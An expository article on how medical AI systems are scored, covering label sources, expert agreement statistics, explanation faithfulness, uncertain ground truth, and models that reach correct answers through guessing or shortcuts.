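# Evaluating AI systems by expert judgement and the quality of their explanations

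## How AI systems are scored, and what counts as an explanation

AI evaluation measures how well an AI system does its task. Developers usually run the system on cases with recorded correct answers and count how often its outputs match. The count is easy to repeat and makes systems easy to compare. But an answer key contains only what people managed to write down (know-what), not the practical skill experts use to reach and check an answer (know-how), and a match does not show that the system had sound grounds for its output. Researchers therefore also ask qualified people to judge outputs directly, and they examine explanations, which are accounts of why a system produced its output.

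### From a scan to a score

A mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, can be used to score an AI system only after someone has recorded the correct answer for it. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a project in which two radiologists did this, each with more than five years of experience in mammography. They had access to the patient's records, her earlier mammograms and the results of any biopsy (a tissue sample) from the following twelve months, and they classified each image as "with pathology" or "without pathology". The recorded class is the image's label. Together, the labels form the ground truth, the set of answers that count as correct when someone scores the system, regardless of where they came from.

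Developers then divide the labelled images. They train the model on the largest part, adjusting it until its outputs fit the labels, and use a smaller part to choose between versions of it. They set aside the rest, the held-out test set, until the end. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, give 80, 10 and 10 per cent as an example of such a split. Their checklist also asks researchers to state whether they split by patient or by image. If images of the same woman appear in both the training and test sets, the test is easier than it looks. A harder test, which Tejani and colleagues call external testing, uses data from elsewhere, such as another hospital.

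Suppose the mammogram is in the test set. The model receives the image without the label and returns a probability, say 0.30, that the image shows pathology. Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn that probability into a yes or a no. With a threshold of 0.10, the output is a yes, which counts as a true positive if the label is "with pathology" and a false positive if the label is "without pathology".

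*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a full set of counts for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The counts are for 894 women from a later study than the one used to develop the model, with a threshold of 10 per cent.

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
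|---|---|---|---|
| Model output "high risk" | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) | 578 |
| Model output "low risk" | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases in which output and label match, here (414 + 296) / 894 = 0.79. Precision is the share of positive outputs that are correct. Of the 578 women in the high-risk group, 414 had a malignant tumour, so precision is 0.72. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real positives that the model detects, here 414 / 434 = 0.95. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (an average that stays close to the lower of the two), here 0.82.

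The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour has a higher estimated risk of malignancy than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and ADNEX reaches 0.91.

All of these numbers can mislead. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a model that calls everybody healthy is 99 per cent accurate but misses every case. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns cardiologists about this problem. F1 leaves out the true negatives, so it depends on which class is called positive. If benign tumours are the positive class, the same table gives an F1 of 0.76. The AUC depends only on the order of the estimates. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the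 AUC, although no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

Another problem with accuracy is that it gives both kinds of error the same weight, whereas a threshold of 10 per cent means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every malignant tumour that gets one. ADNEX's estimates were too low in this group, and when Van Calster and colleagues corrected them, accuracy and F1 both got worse because more women with benign tumours crossed the threshold. They recommend net benefit instead, which gives each false positive one-ninth the weight of a true positive at this threshold and subtracts it, so the model scores 414/894 − (1/9 × 164/894) = 0.44. Giving all 894 women the advanced operation would score 0.43, so at this threshold the model adds less than an AUC of 0.91 might suggest. Clinicians choose the threshold, and discussions in several countries produced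 values from 5 to 40 per cent, so the score depends on expert judgement even before an expert grades any output.

### Where labels come from

The strongest labels come from a later measured outcome. In the mammography project, examination of tissue confirmed the malignant cases, but the benign labels were weaker because they rested only on the two radiologists' agreement. Developers use weaker labels mostly because stronger ones cost more. Zabihollahy, Mankaruos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* that the best available evidence in cancer diagnosis requires long follow-up, tissue diagnosis and molecular tests, and that developers often use expert opinion instead.

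Sometimes an AI system is scored against the opinion of one expert. *RIDGE*, a guideline for models that outline organs or tumours in medical images, allows a single set of outlines per patient for training. For testing, it recommends comparing the model's outlines with those of several experts, typically three or more, because specialists draw these boundaries differently.

A panel can also vote. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis* tested ChatGPT-5 on dental X-rays. Three radiologists with over ten years' experience each read every image without seeing the others' answers or the AI's. They discussed the cases on which they disagreed and settled any remaining disagreements by majority vote.

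The remaining source is old records. Every scan in *Annotation-free multi-organ anomaly detection in abdominal CT using free-text radiology reports* already had a radiologist's report, but the researchers had no tissue diagnosis for many of the scans. For 900 test cases, two trainee radiologists listed the abnormalities that the reports explicitly recorded, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. Another trainee then checked the scans.

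Expert consensus is an imperfect standard even when researchers collect it carefully, and they do not always do so. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* objects to a study of AI software for X-rays of cats and dogs because the majority opinion used as the correct answer included the AI's own opinion, so the software was scored partly against its own output. Tejani and colleagues would like medical researchers to replace the phrase "ground truth" with "reference standard", because "ground truth" suggests a certainty that the labels often lack.

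### How far experts agree

When labels or grades come from experts, it matters whether another expert would have given the same ones. The simplest measure of this inter-rater agreement is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two experts give the same verdict. It is easy to interpret but often overstates how reliably experts agree.

Suppose two experts review the same 100 outputs of an AI system. Each accepts 80 and rejects 20, and they give the same verdict on 80 of the outputs. Percent agreement is 0.80. But two people who each accept four outputs in five would often coincide without looking at the outputs at all. Both would accept with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both would reject with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance alone produces agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that was possible:

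κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The counts explain the low figure. The experts must have both accepted 70 outputs, both rejected 10, and split on the other 20. Each expert therefore accepted half of the 20 outputs that the other rejected, which is not much agreement if the aim is to catch bad outputs. If each expert had accepted 50 outputs and the two had still agreed on 80, kappa would have been 0.6. One should therefore be careful when comparing kappas between sets with very different acceptance rates.

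Cohen's kappa compares two raters and, in its basic form, treats all disagreements alike. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count a difference between grades 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the two experts above, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa.

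For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things graded rather than from differences between graders or noise. Different versions of the ICC can give different results for the same scores. If one expert gives three answers 2, 3 and 4 points and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the ICC for consistency is a perfect 1, while the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67.

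Experts can agree and still be wrong, because people with the same training can share a mistake. Still, Tejani and colleagues ask researchers to report how much their annotators varied, which consensus labels tend to hide. The mammography project included only images on which both radiologists agreed, so it did not assess variation between them. The dental study states that reliability testing did not apply because its standard rested on consensus. That seems a missed chance, since the three radiologists had read every image independently before they conferred, and those readings could have been used to calculate agreement.

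### What counts as an explanation

Not every AI system needs to provide explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give sorting post by postal code as an example of a task that doesn't require them. They argue that the need for explanations comes from incompleteness, which means that the formal statement of the problem leaves out something people care about. For instance, a clinical system might aim to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. Scoring the system against its stated goal will not reveal this omission, but an explanation might.

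The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. One way to calculate these numbers is to delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. For images, the result is usually a saliency map, a coloured overlay on the regions that mattered. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of fact-checking a claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Attribution might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Those words are relevant, but they don't show that the verdict depends on matching "the most populous county in the USA" in the claim to "Los Angeles County" in the evidence. Some newer methods score pairs of phrases to capture such links.

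An extracted rationale is a passage copied from the input and offered as support for the output. In the same example, it could be the evidence sentence that names Los Angeles County.

Other explanations consist of cases. A system can show earlier cases that resemble the present one, or it can show a counterfactual. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) defines a counterfactual as the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different output. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that a somewhat higher income would have been enough. Useful counterfactuals change few things, and only things the person can change. However, Stefanowski reports that even very similar methods for finding counterfactuals produce markedly different results.

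Language models can also write out reasons in ordinary prose, either as a justification after the answer or as reasoning before it, which researchers call chain-of-thought. Sun notes that chain-of-thought began mainly as a way to get better answers, and its value as an explanation is a separate matter. A justification written after the answer cannot have influenced it, but reasoning written before the answer may also be a rationalisation.

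An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually led the model to its output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two apart. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not match how the model works. The judge would be better off with an obviously poor explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who knew the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested on the model itself.

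### Three levels of evaluation

In their 2017 paper Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, and researchers still use the scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with experts doing their real work, or a shortened version of it. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of radiologists testing software that marks fractures in X-rays. The researcher measures whether the experts do the task better, such as by spotting more errors, and ideally compares the system's explanations with ones that people wrote. This method gives the most direct evidence that an explanation is useful, but it is also the most expensive because it takes experts' time.

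Human-grounded evaluation replaces the experts with lay people and the task with a simpler one. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change in the input for the output to change. In forward simulation they see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Stefanowski describes an online survey in which 148 people picked the best explanations of why an image classifier had recognised an animal. A method called ProtoPNet scored highest overall, with 1,045 points against 763 and 643 for the other two methods, but respondents with no experience of explanation methods preferred ACE, one of those two. Such a survey measures plausibility, which varies with the audience.

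Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure instead of human participants, such as the depth of a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions), on the assumption that people find shorter trees easier to follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question, though they also allowed it for immature methods and where such experiments would be unethical. However, according to Stefanowski, tests without people now dominate the literature, and one review of 381 papers found that only 5 per cent focused on evaluating explanation methods in any depth.

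Even a successful trial with experts does not show that a system's explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because the odd-looking highlights would lead them to distrust the wrong outputs, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its outputs.

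## When labels leave out what experts know

Labels leave out experts' know-how. Radiologists at a major US hospital learned how much this can matter when they tried five AI tools in 2019.

### Five tools in one radiology department

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed the department for eleven months, sitting in on 31 evaluation meetings and holding 22 interviews. Most of the 23 managers in the study were practising radiologists who also helped decide which tools their sections should adopt. All five tools classified or outlined something in medical images, and all came with high scores.

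| Tool | Reported score | Developers' labels | Labels in the hospital's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three tumour regions | Outlines by one of four experts, revised and approved by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Mammograms | 0.93, or 0.11 above radiologists | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
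| Breast ultrasound | 0.88, or about 0.05 above experts | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists |

Most of these scores are AUCs. The brain tumour scores measure how far the tool's outline overlaps with the expert's.

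None of the tools met expectations in the hospital's own trials. The tumour tool's outlines included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. Lebovitz and colleagues report the managers' reactions but not the trial scores, so it is hard to say how far each tool fell short. They describe in detail how the managers looked for an explanation.

With the mammogram tool, the managers focused on earlier images. Radiologists compare a mammogram with the patient's previous ones, and the profession regards failure to do so as malpractice. The readers in the developers' study saw only the current image, because the developers wanted people and software to work from the same material. One manager objected that this was "not even close to real practice". Lebovitz and colleagues describe these readers as labelling the cases, although they also list biopsy as the source of the tool's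 labels. If the labels did come from biopsies, the missing images still matter, because the tool's 0.11 lead would be over radiologists who had to work without one of their basic methods.

The ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images, and managers complained that it ignored clinical information they considered very important. It also slowed work down, because someone had to draw a box around each lesion in two views. The managers could not establish that either breast tool would bring a benefit, and the future of both remained unclear.

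Physicians watch for changes at a tumour's edges, so for the tumour tool, the managers projected an outline by their own neuroradiologist on a screen to see how good it was. They found patchy areas at the tumour's core, then described very different ways they would have drawn the borders. The outline met the department's protocol, and one manager wondered whether the protocol was any good. The bone age tool, which estimates a child's skeletal maturity from a hand X-ray, raised similar doubts. Radiologists compare the hand with pictures in an atlas, but they use different atlases and methods, and the same radiologist may give different answers on different days. One manager admitted having no idea how good the department's own experts were at the task.

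The hospital nevertheless took both of these tools further, along with the chest tool. Managers thought their existing way of measuring tumours was so poor that almost anything would be better. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so a false alarm did little harm. Managers even changed its label for enlarged hearts from "abnormal" to "normal" so that those cases would not jump the queue. The two tools that stalled were those whose developers had used biopsies. Managers evidently considered how much harm an error would do and how well the hospital coped without the tool, as well as the quality of the labels.

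The study cannot show that missing expertise caused the poor results. The tumour tool's developers had used pristine research images, while the hospital used everyday ones. Local standards for bone age may have differed from the developers'. For both breast tools, the hospital's labels were weaker than the developers', so some of the tools' apparent errors may have been the radiologist's. The study does show that these managers could learn little from an AUC of 0.93 about whether a tool would help them.

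### Know-what and know-how

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the managers' difficulty using a distinction that goes back to two philosophers. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. If every skilled act required consulting a rule first, consulting the rule would itself be a skilled act that required another rule, and so on without end. In the 1950s and 1960s, Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for the part of knowledge that people cannot fully put into words. People can recognise a face, for example, without being able to say how.

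In radiology the diagnosis is know-what. Know-how includes comparing earlier images, judging when an image is too poor to rely on, ordering another scan and calling a colleague. Radiologists depend on these practices because their conclusions are often uncertain. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at 10 to 20 per cent of cases. They add that radiologists accused of malpractice over a wrong diagnosis can defend themselves by showing that they followed professional standards. The profession therefore judges its members partly by how they work, while developers judge an AI tool only by its answers. Whether the tool asks for an earlier mammogram doesn't affect its score.

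A machine learning model may pick up patterns in an image that no expert has described, so some developers hope that machine learning avoids this problem. But a model cannot learn to use an earlier mammogram that nobody gave it, and if the labels are uncertain, it learns from uncertain answers.

### How split votes distort a score

Uncertain labels would make accuracy hard to interpret even if know-what were all that mattered. Suppose ten experts label 1,000 cases "yes" or "no", and the majority vote becomes the label. All ten agree on 500 cases and split six to four on the other 500.

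Now an eleventh expert with the same training takes the test. This expert matches the label on all 500 unanimous cases and on about 60 per cent of the split ones (another 300), and so scores 80 per cent. A model that predicts the majority vote perfectly scores 100 per cent, and its 20-point lead makes it appear superhuman.

Most of that lead comes from using the vote as the answer key. Scored against individual experts instead, the model agrees with a fresh expert on 80 per cent of cases. Two fresh experts agree with each other on 76 per cent, because on a split case they both give the majority answer with probability 0.36 and both give the minority answer with probability 0.16. The model's lead is then 4 points.

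The perfect score also does not measure how often the majority is right. If later tests show that the majority was right on all the unanimous cases but on only 70 per cent of the split ones, the model is correct 85 per cent of the time. A single expert who is equally likely to side with the majority whether it is right or wrong is correct 77 per cent of the time. The model is better than a single expert because it matches the combined judgement of ten, but it also makes 150 errors that its score does not show.

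A fairer comparison scores the model and a human expert against the same colleagues. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses cases that three dermatologists each reviewed, and scores one dermatologist and the models against an answer key based on the other two. This requires each expert's separate answers, which published datasets often merge. Of the 318 cases that all three dermatologists considered gradable, only 78 were used in the evaluation, and the dermatologists were less confident on those 78 than on the rest.

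### When a weak model looks like an expert

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turns the arithmetic above into a general model. It treats a new expert's answer as a biased coin toss that lands on the majority answer with probability p, the share of experts who gave that answer. Expected accuracy is then the average of p over all cases, here (500 × 1 + 500 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 0.80. If p is 0.6 for every case, an expert who labels 100 cases has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on 80 or more. If p is 0.9, the chance is 99 per cent.

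F1 falls even further when a condition is rare. If the majority sees the condition in one case in a hundred, an expert who follows the majority 90 per cent of the time can expect an F1 of 0.15.

By the same reasoning, uncertain labels can make a weak system look closer to an expert than it is. Someone who guesses by tossing a fair coin matches half the labels, however much the experts agree. That is 50 percentage points below an expert on unanimous cases, but only 10 points below on cases where experts split six to four. Adding split cases to a test therefore makes it harder to distinguish an expert from a novice.

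Elangovan and colleagues checked this on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labelled each of 500 X-rays, and three others supplied the human comparison. Where the five had split three to two, those three averaged 63 per cent accuracy, close to the 60 per cent that the coin model predicts. Where the five were unanimous, the average was 95 per cent. The researchers then tested several AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, two models from late 2025. Gemini 3 produced these results for two of the findings:

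| Finding | Vote of the five radiologists | X-rays | F1: radiologists / Gemini 3 | Accuracy: radiologists / Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | All cases | 500 | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.81 / 0.75 |
| | Split 3 to 2 | 142 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| | Unanimous | 162 | 0.70 / 0.35 | 0.98 / 0.91 |
| Support devices, such as tubes | All cases | 500 | 0.93 / 0.78 | 0.93 / 0.72 |
| | Split 3 to 2 | 50 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.62 |
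| | Unanimous | 345 | 0.98 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.72 |

Elangovan and colleagues highlight enlarged hearts, where an overall F1 gap of 0.02 grows to 0.35 on unanimous cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays show an enlarged heart, so a few errors can change F1 a lot. The gap in accuracy barely changes. The results for support devices are much better evidence. Nearly half of the 345 unanimous X-rays show a device, and the accuracy gap grows from 5 points on split cases to 26 on unanimous ones.

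Split cases can also mislead developers who compare two versions of a model. On the three-to-two cases, the older Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3, while the unanimous cases showed the opposite. A larger set of about 200,000 mammography screenings gave similar results, but the researchers had no independent reader for it and simulated one from the labels, so the results were partly bound to agree with the theory.

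They recommend that evaluators report results separately for each level of agreement, along with the number of cases and the share of positives at each level. This seems sensible, but five votes are only a rough measure of agreement. If 80 per cent of all radiologists would call an X-ray positive, a panel of five will still be unanimous about a third of the time. Another weakness is that unanimous cases tend to be the easy ones, whereas a doctor may most want help with the others.

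### Scoring without a single right answer

An evaluator can keep the uncertainty in the answer key instead of setting uncertain cases aside. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) developed a way to do this for photographs of skin conditions. Dermatologists had ranked possible diagnoses for each case, choosing from 419 conditions. Earlier work had weighted each diagnosis by its rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on), added up the weights and treated the diagnosis with the highest total as the truth.

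Stutz and colleagues replace that single winner with many possible sets of probabilities for the conditions. For each case, a statistical model generates 1,000 sets that are reasonably consistent with the dermatologists' lists. The evaluator uses a setting called reliability to express how much they trust the dermatologists, and more trust makes the sets vary less. A case's annotation certainty is the largest share of sets that have the same most probable condition. An AI model's uncertainty-adjusted accuracy on a case is the share of sets whose most probable condition is among the model's predictions, and the evaluator averages this over all cases.

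In one of their examples, six dermatologists ranked possible diagnoses. Two put haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, alone in first place. One named only melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and another ranked haemangioma, melanoma and a skin tag equally. The remaining two put other conditions first. Model A's top three diagnoses included haemangioma but not melanoma, while model B's included both. If haemangioma were the only correct answer, both models would be right. Under the new method, model A scored 70 per cent and model B 100 per cent, which better reflects the danger of leaving melanoma off the list.

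Across the dataset, at least a quarter of the cases had substantial annotation uncertainty. Accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points across the 1,000 answer keys, which can be enough to change the choice between two models. When Stutz and colleagues required a model's top two or three conditions to match the most probable ones as a set, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the models changed. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk helped, but many cases remained uncertain.

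Nobody knows the right reliability setting, so the researchers report results for a range of settings instead of one definitive number. The results also depend on the choice of statistical model. With a different one, model A's score in the example drops from 70 to 52 per cent. Ordinary scoring depends on a reliability setting too, since it amounts to trusting the annotators completely, but evaluators rarely acknowledge this.

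Soft labels are a simpler option. If six of ten experts see a tumour, the label is 0.6 instead of "yes". Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, adapt common measures to such labels. To calculate the soft AUC, they take every pair of cases and multiply the share of experts who called the higher-ranked case positive by the share who called the lower-ranked one negative. They then add up the products and divide by the total of the positive shares times the total of the negative shares.

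Suppose all ten experts call case A positive, six call B positive and nobody calls C positive. By majority vote A and B are positive, so a model that ranks the cases A, B, C and a model that ranks them B, A, C both get an ordinary AUC of 1. The positive shares add up to 1.6 and the negative shares to 1.4. The soft AUC for the order A, B, C is

(1 × 0.4 + 1 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) / (1.6 × 1.4) = 0.89

For the order B, A, C it is 0.71, because that model ranked a doubtful case above a certain one. Even the best order is below 1, because the experts disagreed about B.

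Lionetti and colleagues compared four image-recognition networks on nine tasks involving skin lesions and chest X-rays, and the soft measures often changed which network ranked first. An old design, VGG-16, did best on several tasks. The soft measures also gave more stable rankings when they resampled the annotations. However, the study compared only four networks, and groups of students rather than dermatologists rated the skin lesions.

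A more basic objection to soft measures is that a model can match the distribution of experts' answers without making good decisions. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) discusses soft accuracy, which Kurniawan and colleagues proposed in 2025. It measures the overlap between the model's probabilities and the distribution of human answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the model that always backs the majority with full confidence would get 0.6 on each split case and 0.8 overall, while a model that answered "60 per cent yes" on the split cases would get full marks. But if four dermatologists in ten suspect melanoma, a biopsy may well be the right choice, and soft accuracy ignores the harm that skipping it could do. Elangovan and colleagues add that no measure can make up for experts disagreeing so much that tossing a coin does almost as well, although they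 acknowledge that they have not proved this for agreement statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha.

### When models and experts fail on the same cases

All of these methods estimate uncertainty from disagreement among experts, so they cannot detect a mistake that most experts make. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, looked for such mistakes in close-up images of skin lesions. They trained five kinds of neural network and found 823 images that all five misclassified. If the networks' errors had fallen on images at random, the expected number would have been between 0 and 3.

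The researchers then showed 190 of these difficult images, and 80 that all the networks had classified correctly, to six dermatologists who each had over 20 years' experience. The dermatologists matched the recorded diagnosis 66.2 per cent of the time on the easier images and 29.6 per cent on the difficult ones. On the difficult images, Cohen's kappa between their diagnoses and the recorded ones was only 0.08, and they did not identify any of the basal cell carcinomas, a common type of skin cancer.

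Bad labels are an unlikely explanation. The researchers could trace the label's source for 254 of the difficult images, and in 245 of these a laboratory had examined the tissue. Poor image quality is part of the reason, since the dermatologists considered 18 of the 270 images too blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose. They also couldn't touch the lesion or examine the patient, which would normally help them.

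These results show how treating consensus as ground truth can reward wrong answers. In the difficult group, the dermatologists reached a majority diagnosis on 58 melanomas, and the majority called 18 of them ordinary moles. If those diagnoses had been used as labels, a model that also called the 18 melanomas moles would have been marked correct on all of them. Cino and colleagues show that the networks and the dermatologists failed on the same images, though not that they usually chose the same wrong diagnosis. Even so, these shared failures make expert agreement with a model weak evidence that the model is right.

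### Would better labels solve the problem?

One reply is that developers should get better labels, from biopsies, long follow-up or larger panels of experts. This works in the melanoma cases, where biopsies exposed errors that a panel would have accepted as correct. Three of the five tools in the hospital study also had a stronger standard available in principle: biopsy or long-term outcomes for the two breast tools, and CT scans or follow-up for the chest tool.

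However, doctors don't biopsy everyone. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, tissue results supplied the labels mainly for suspicious lesions, and two senior physicians judged the rest from the images. The labels are therefore weakest for the lesions that worried doctors least, which is also where a missed cancer would be. Biopsies also need expert interpretation. When six specialists read the same 73 skin biopsies for *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, they all agreed on only 43. They split three to three on five cases, and in four others most of them saw a wart where the original label was cancer. Their pooled votes still matched the original labels closely (AUC 0.97), so biopsy remains much better than a glance at a photograph. The evidence for melanoma is less reassuring. Lionetti and colleagues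 cite a study of 60 cases at three Spanish hospitals in which agreement between pathologists reached a kappa of only about 0.5.

Evaluators who use long follow-up have to decide how long it should be. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* scored the same radiologists' readings against cancers diagnosed within different periods. The radiologists had detected 93 per cent of the cancers diagnosed within 12 months, 73 per cent within 24, 54 per cent within 36 and 33 per cent within 48. They clearly outperformed three AI systems over the shorter periods and were level with them at 36 months. A short period favours the radiologists because many of the cancers diagnosed soon after a scan are found when a radiologist calls the patient back. A long period includes tumours that may not have been visible, or may not have existed, at the time of the scan.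 Neither period is simply correct, so a claim that a system outperforms radiologists means little without the length of follow-up.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes between experts who express their own view inconsistently and experts who hold different views about the right label. A larger panel averages out the inconsistency but doesn't remove the disagreement. It also makes the majority vote more stable. If 60 per cent of all experts favour an answer, a panel of five will vote against it 32 per cent of the time, and a panel of 25 only 15 per cent of the time. But the experts are still split 60–40, so another expert will match the majority on only 60 per cent of such cases.

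Stutz and colleagues found that 178 images in a well-known set of everyday photographs remained uncertain even with about 50 annotators per image. When they discussed disputed skin cases with two dermatologists, the dermatologists attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. For such cases, a second photograph or a question to the patient would help more than asking many more annotators. An AI system's measured accuracy can also depend heavily on who sits on the panel, as in a study cited by *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026).

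Some tasks have no better label. Lebovitz and colleagues found that further testing could do little to settle a child's bone age or the exact border of a brain tumour. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes a similar problem with multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow. The diagnosis requires at least 10 per cent of the marrow cells to be abnormal plasma cells of a single origin, but plasma cells vary continuously in appearance, and experienced specialists disagree about borderline ones. Follow-up may show whether the patient becomes ill, but not whether a particular cell belonged in the count. Gitau concludes that 94 per cent accuracy against such labels does not mean the system is right about the patient 94 per cent of the time.

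The problem extends beyond medicine. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Lebovitz and colleagues advise managers to examine a tool's ground truth before trusting its accuracy. They give the example of software that learns from job candidates marked "good" or "not good". An employer can later see how the people it hired performed, but not how the rejected candidates would have performed.

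When an outcome is available, using it in the labels improves their know-what but adds no know-how. A biopsy can show that a tool was wrong about a mammogram, but not that a radiologist would have asked for the earlier images first. Lebovitz and colleagues therefore recommend that developers in fields with well-established knowledge train and test their tools on measures closer to how experts work. They recommend that human experts keep the final decision where knowledge is highly uncertain.

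## Right answers reached for wrong reasons

A right answer counts towards a system's accuracy whether or not the system had sound grounds for it, because even a label confirmed by biopsy records only the answer. The system may have guessed, made two errors that cancelled out, or relied on a shortcut, which is a clue that appears with the right answer in the available data but has no dependable connection with it.

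### Guesses, cancelling errors and shortcuts

Guessing matters most in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions and picks at random among five options on the rest. It will score about 60 per cent, and one in six of its correct answers will be lucky guesses. An evaluator can subtract the expected number of lucky guesses from the total, but cannot tell which answers those were.

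Multiple-choice options can also give away the answer. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical thinking with multiple images*, built a test from radiologists' teaching cases and found that the correct diagnosis was the longest of the five options in over half of the questions. They think this is because correct diagnoses tend to be worded more specifically for the patient. Models scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher on those questions, so the researchers removed some of them.

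*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model that works out 15 per cent of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gets 12, which is the correct answer. Advani points out that the multiplier should have been 0.15. The model also multiplied incorrectly, since 80 × 0.2 is 16, and this second error cancelled the first.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known example of a shortcut in hospital data. In the 1990s, a project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and one of its models learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment helped them survive. The model's predictions would therefore also have matched the outcomes of new patients at the same hospitals. But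 the project wanted to identify low-risk patients who could stay at home, and sending asthma patients home would have taken away the treatment that made their risk low.

The researchers noticed the problem because this model consisted of rules that people could read. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but they decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody had spotted.

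### High scores without the image

Models that take both images and text have more shortcuts, because the text of a question may contain enough clues to answer it without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from 2025 the questions from six image benchmarks without the images. The models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy, and medical benchmarks were especially easy to answer this way. Guessing accounts for some of this retained accuracy. If a model scores 60 per cent with the images and 45 per cent without them, it keeps three-quarters of its accuracy, but guessing alone would give it 20 per cent on five-option questions.

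In their next experiment, the researchers trained a small language model that could not process images on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On questions held back for testing, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average, which chance cannot explain. It also wrote explanations for X-rays it had never received, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that it read X-rays better than a radiologist.

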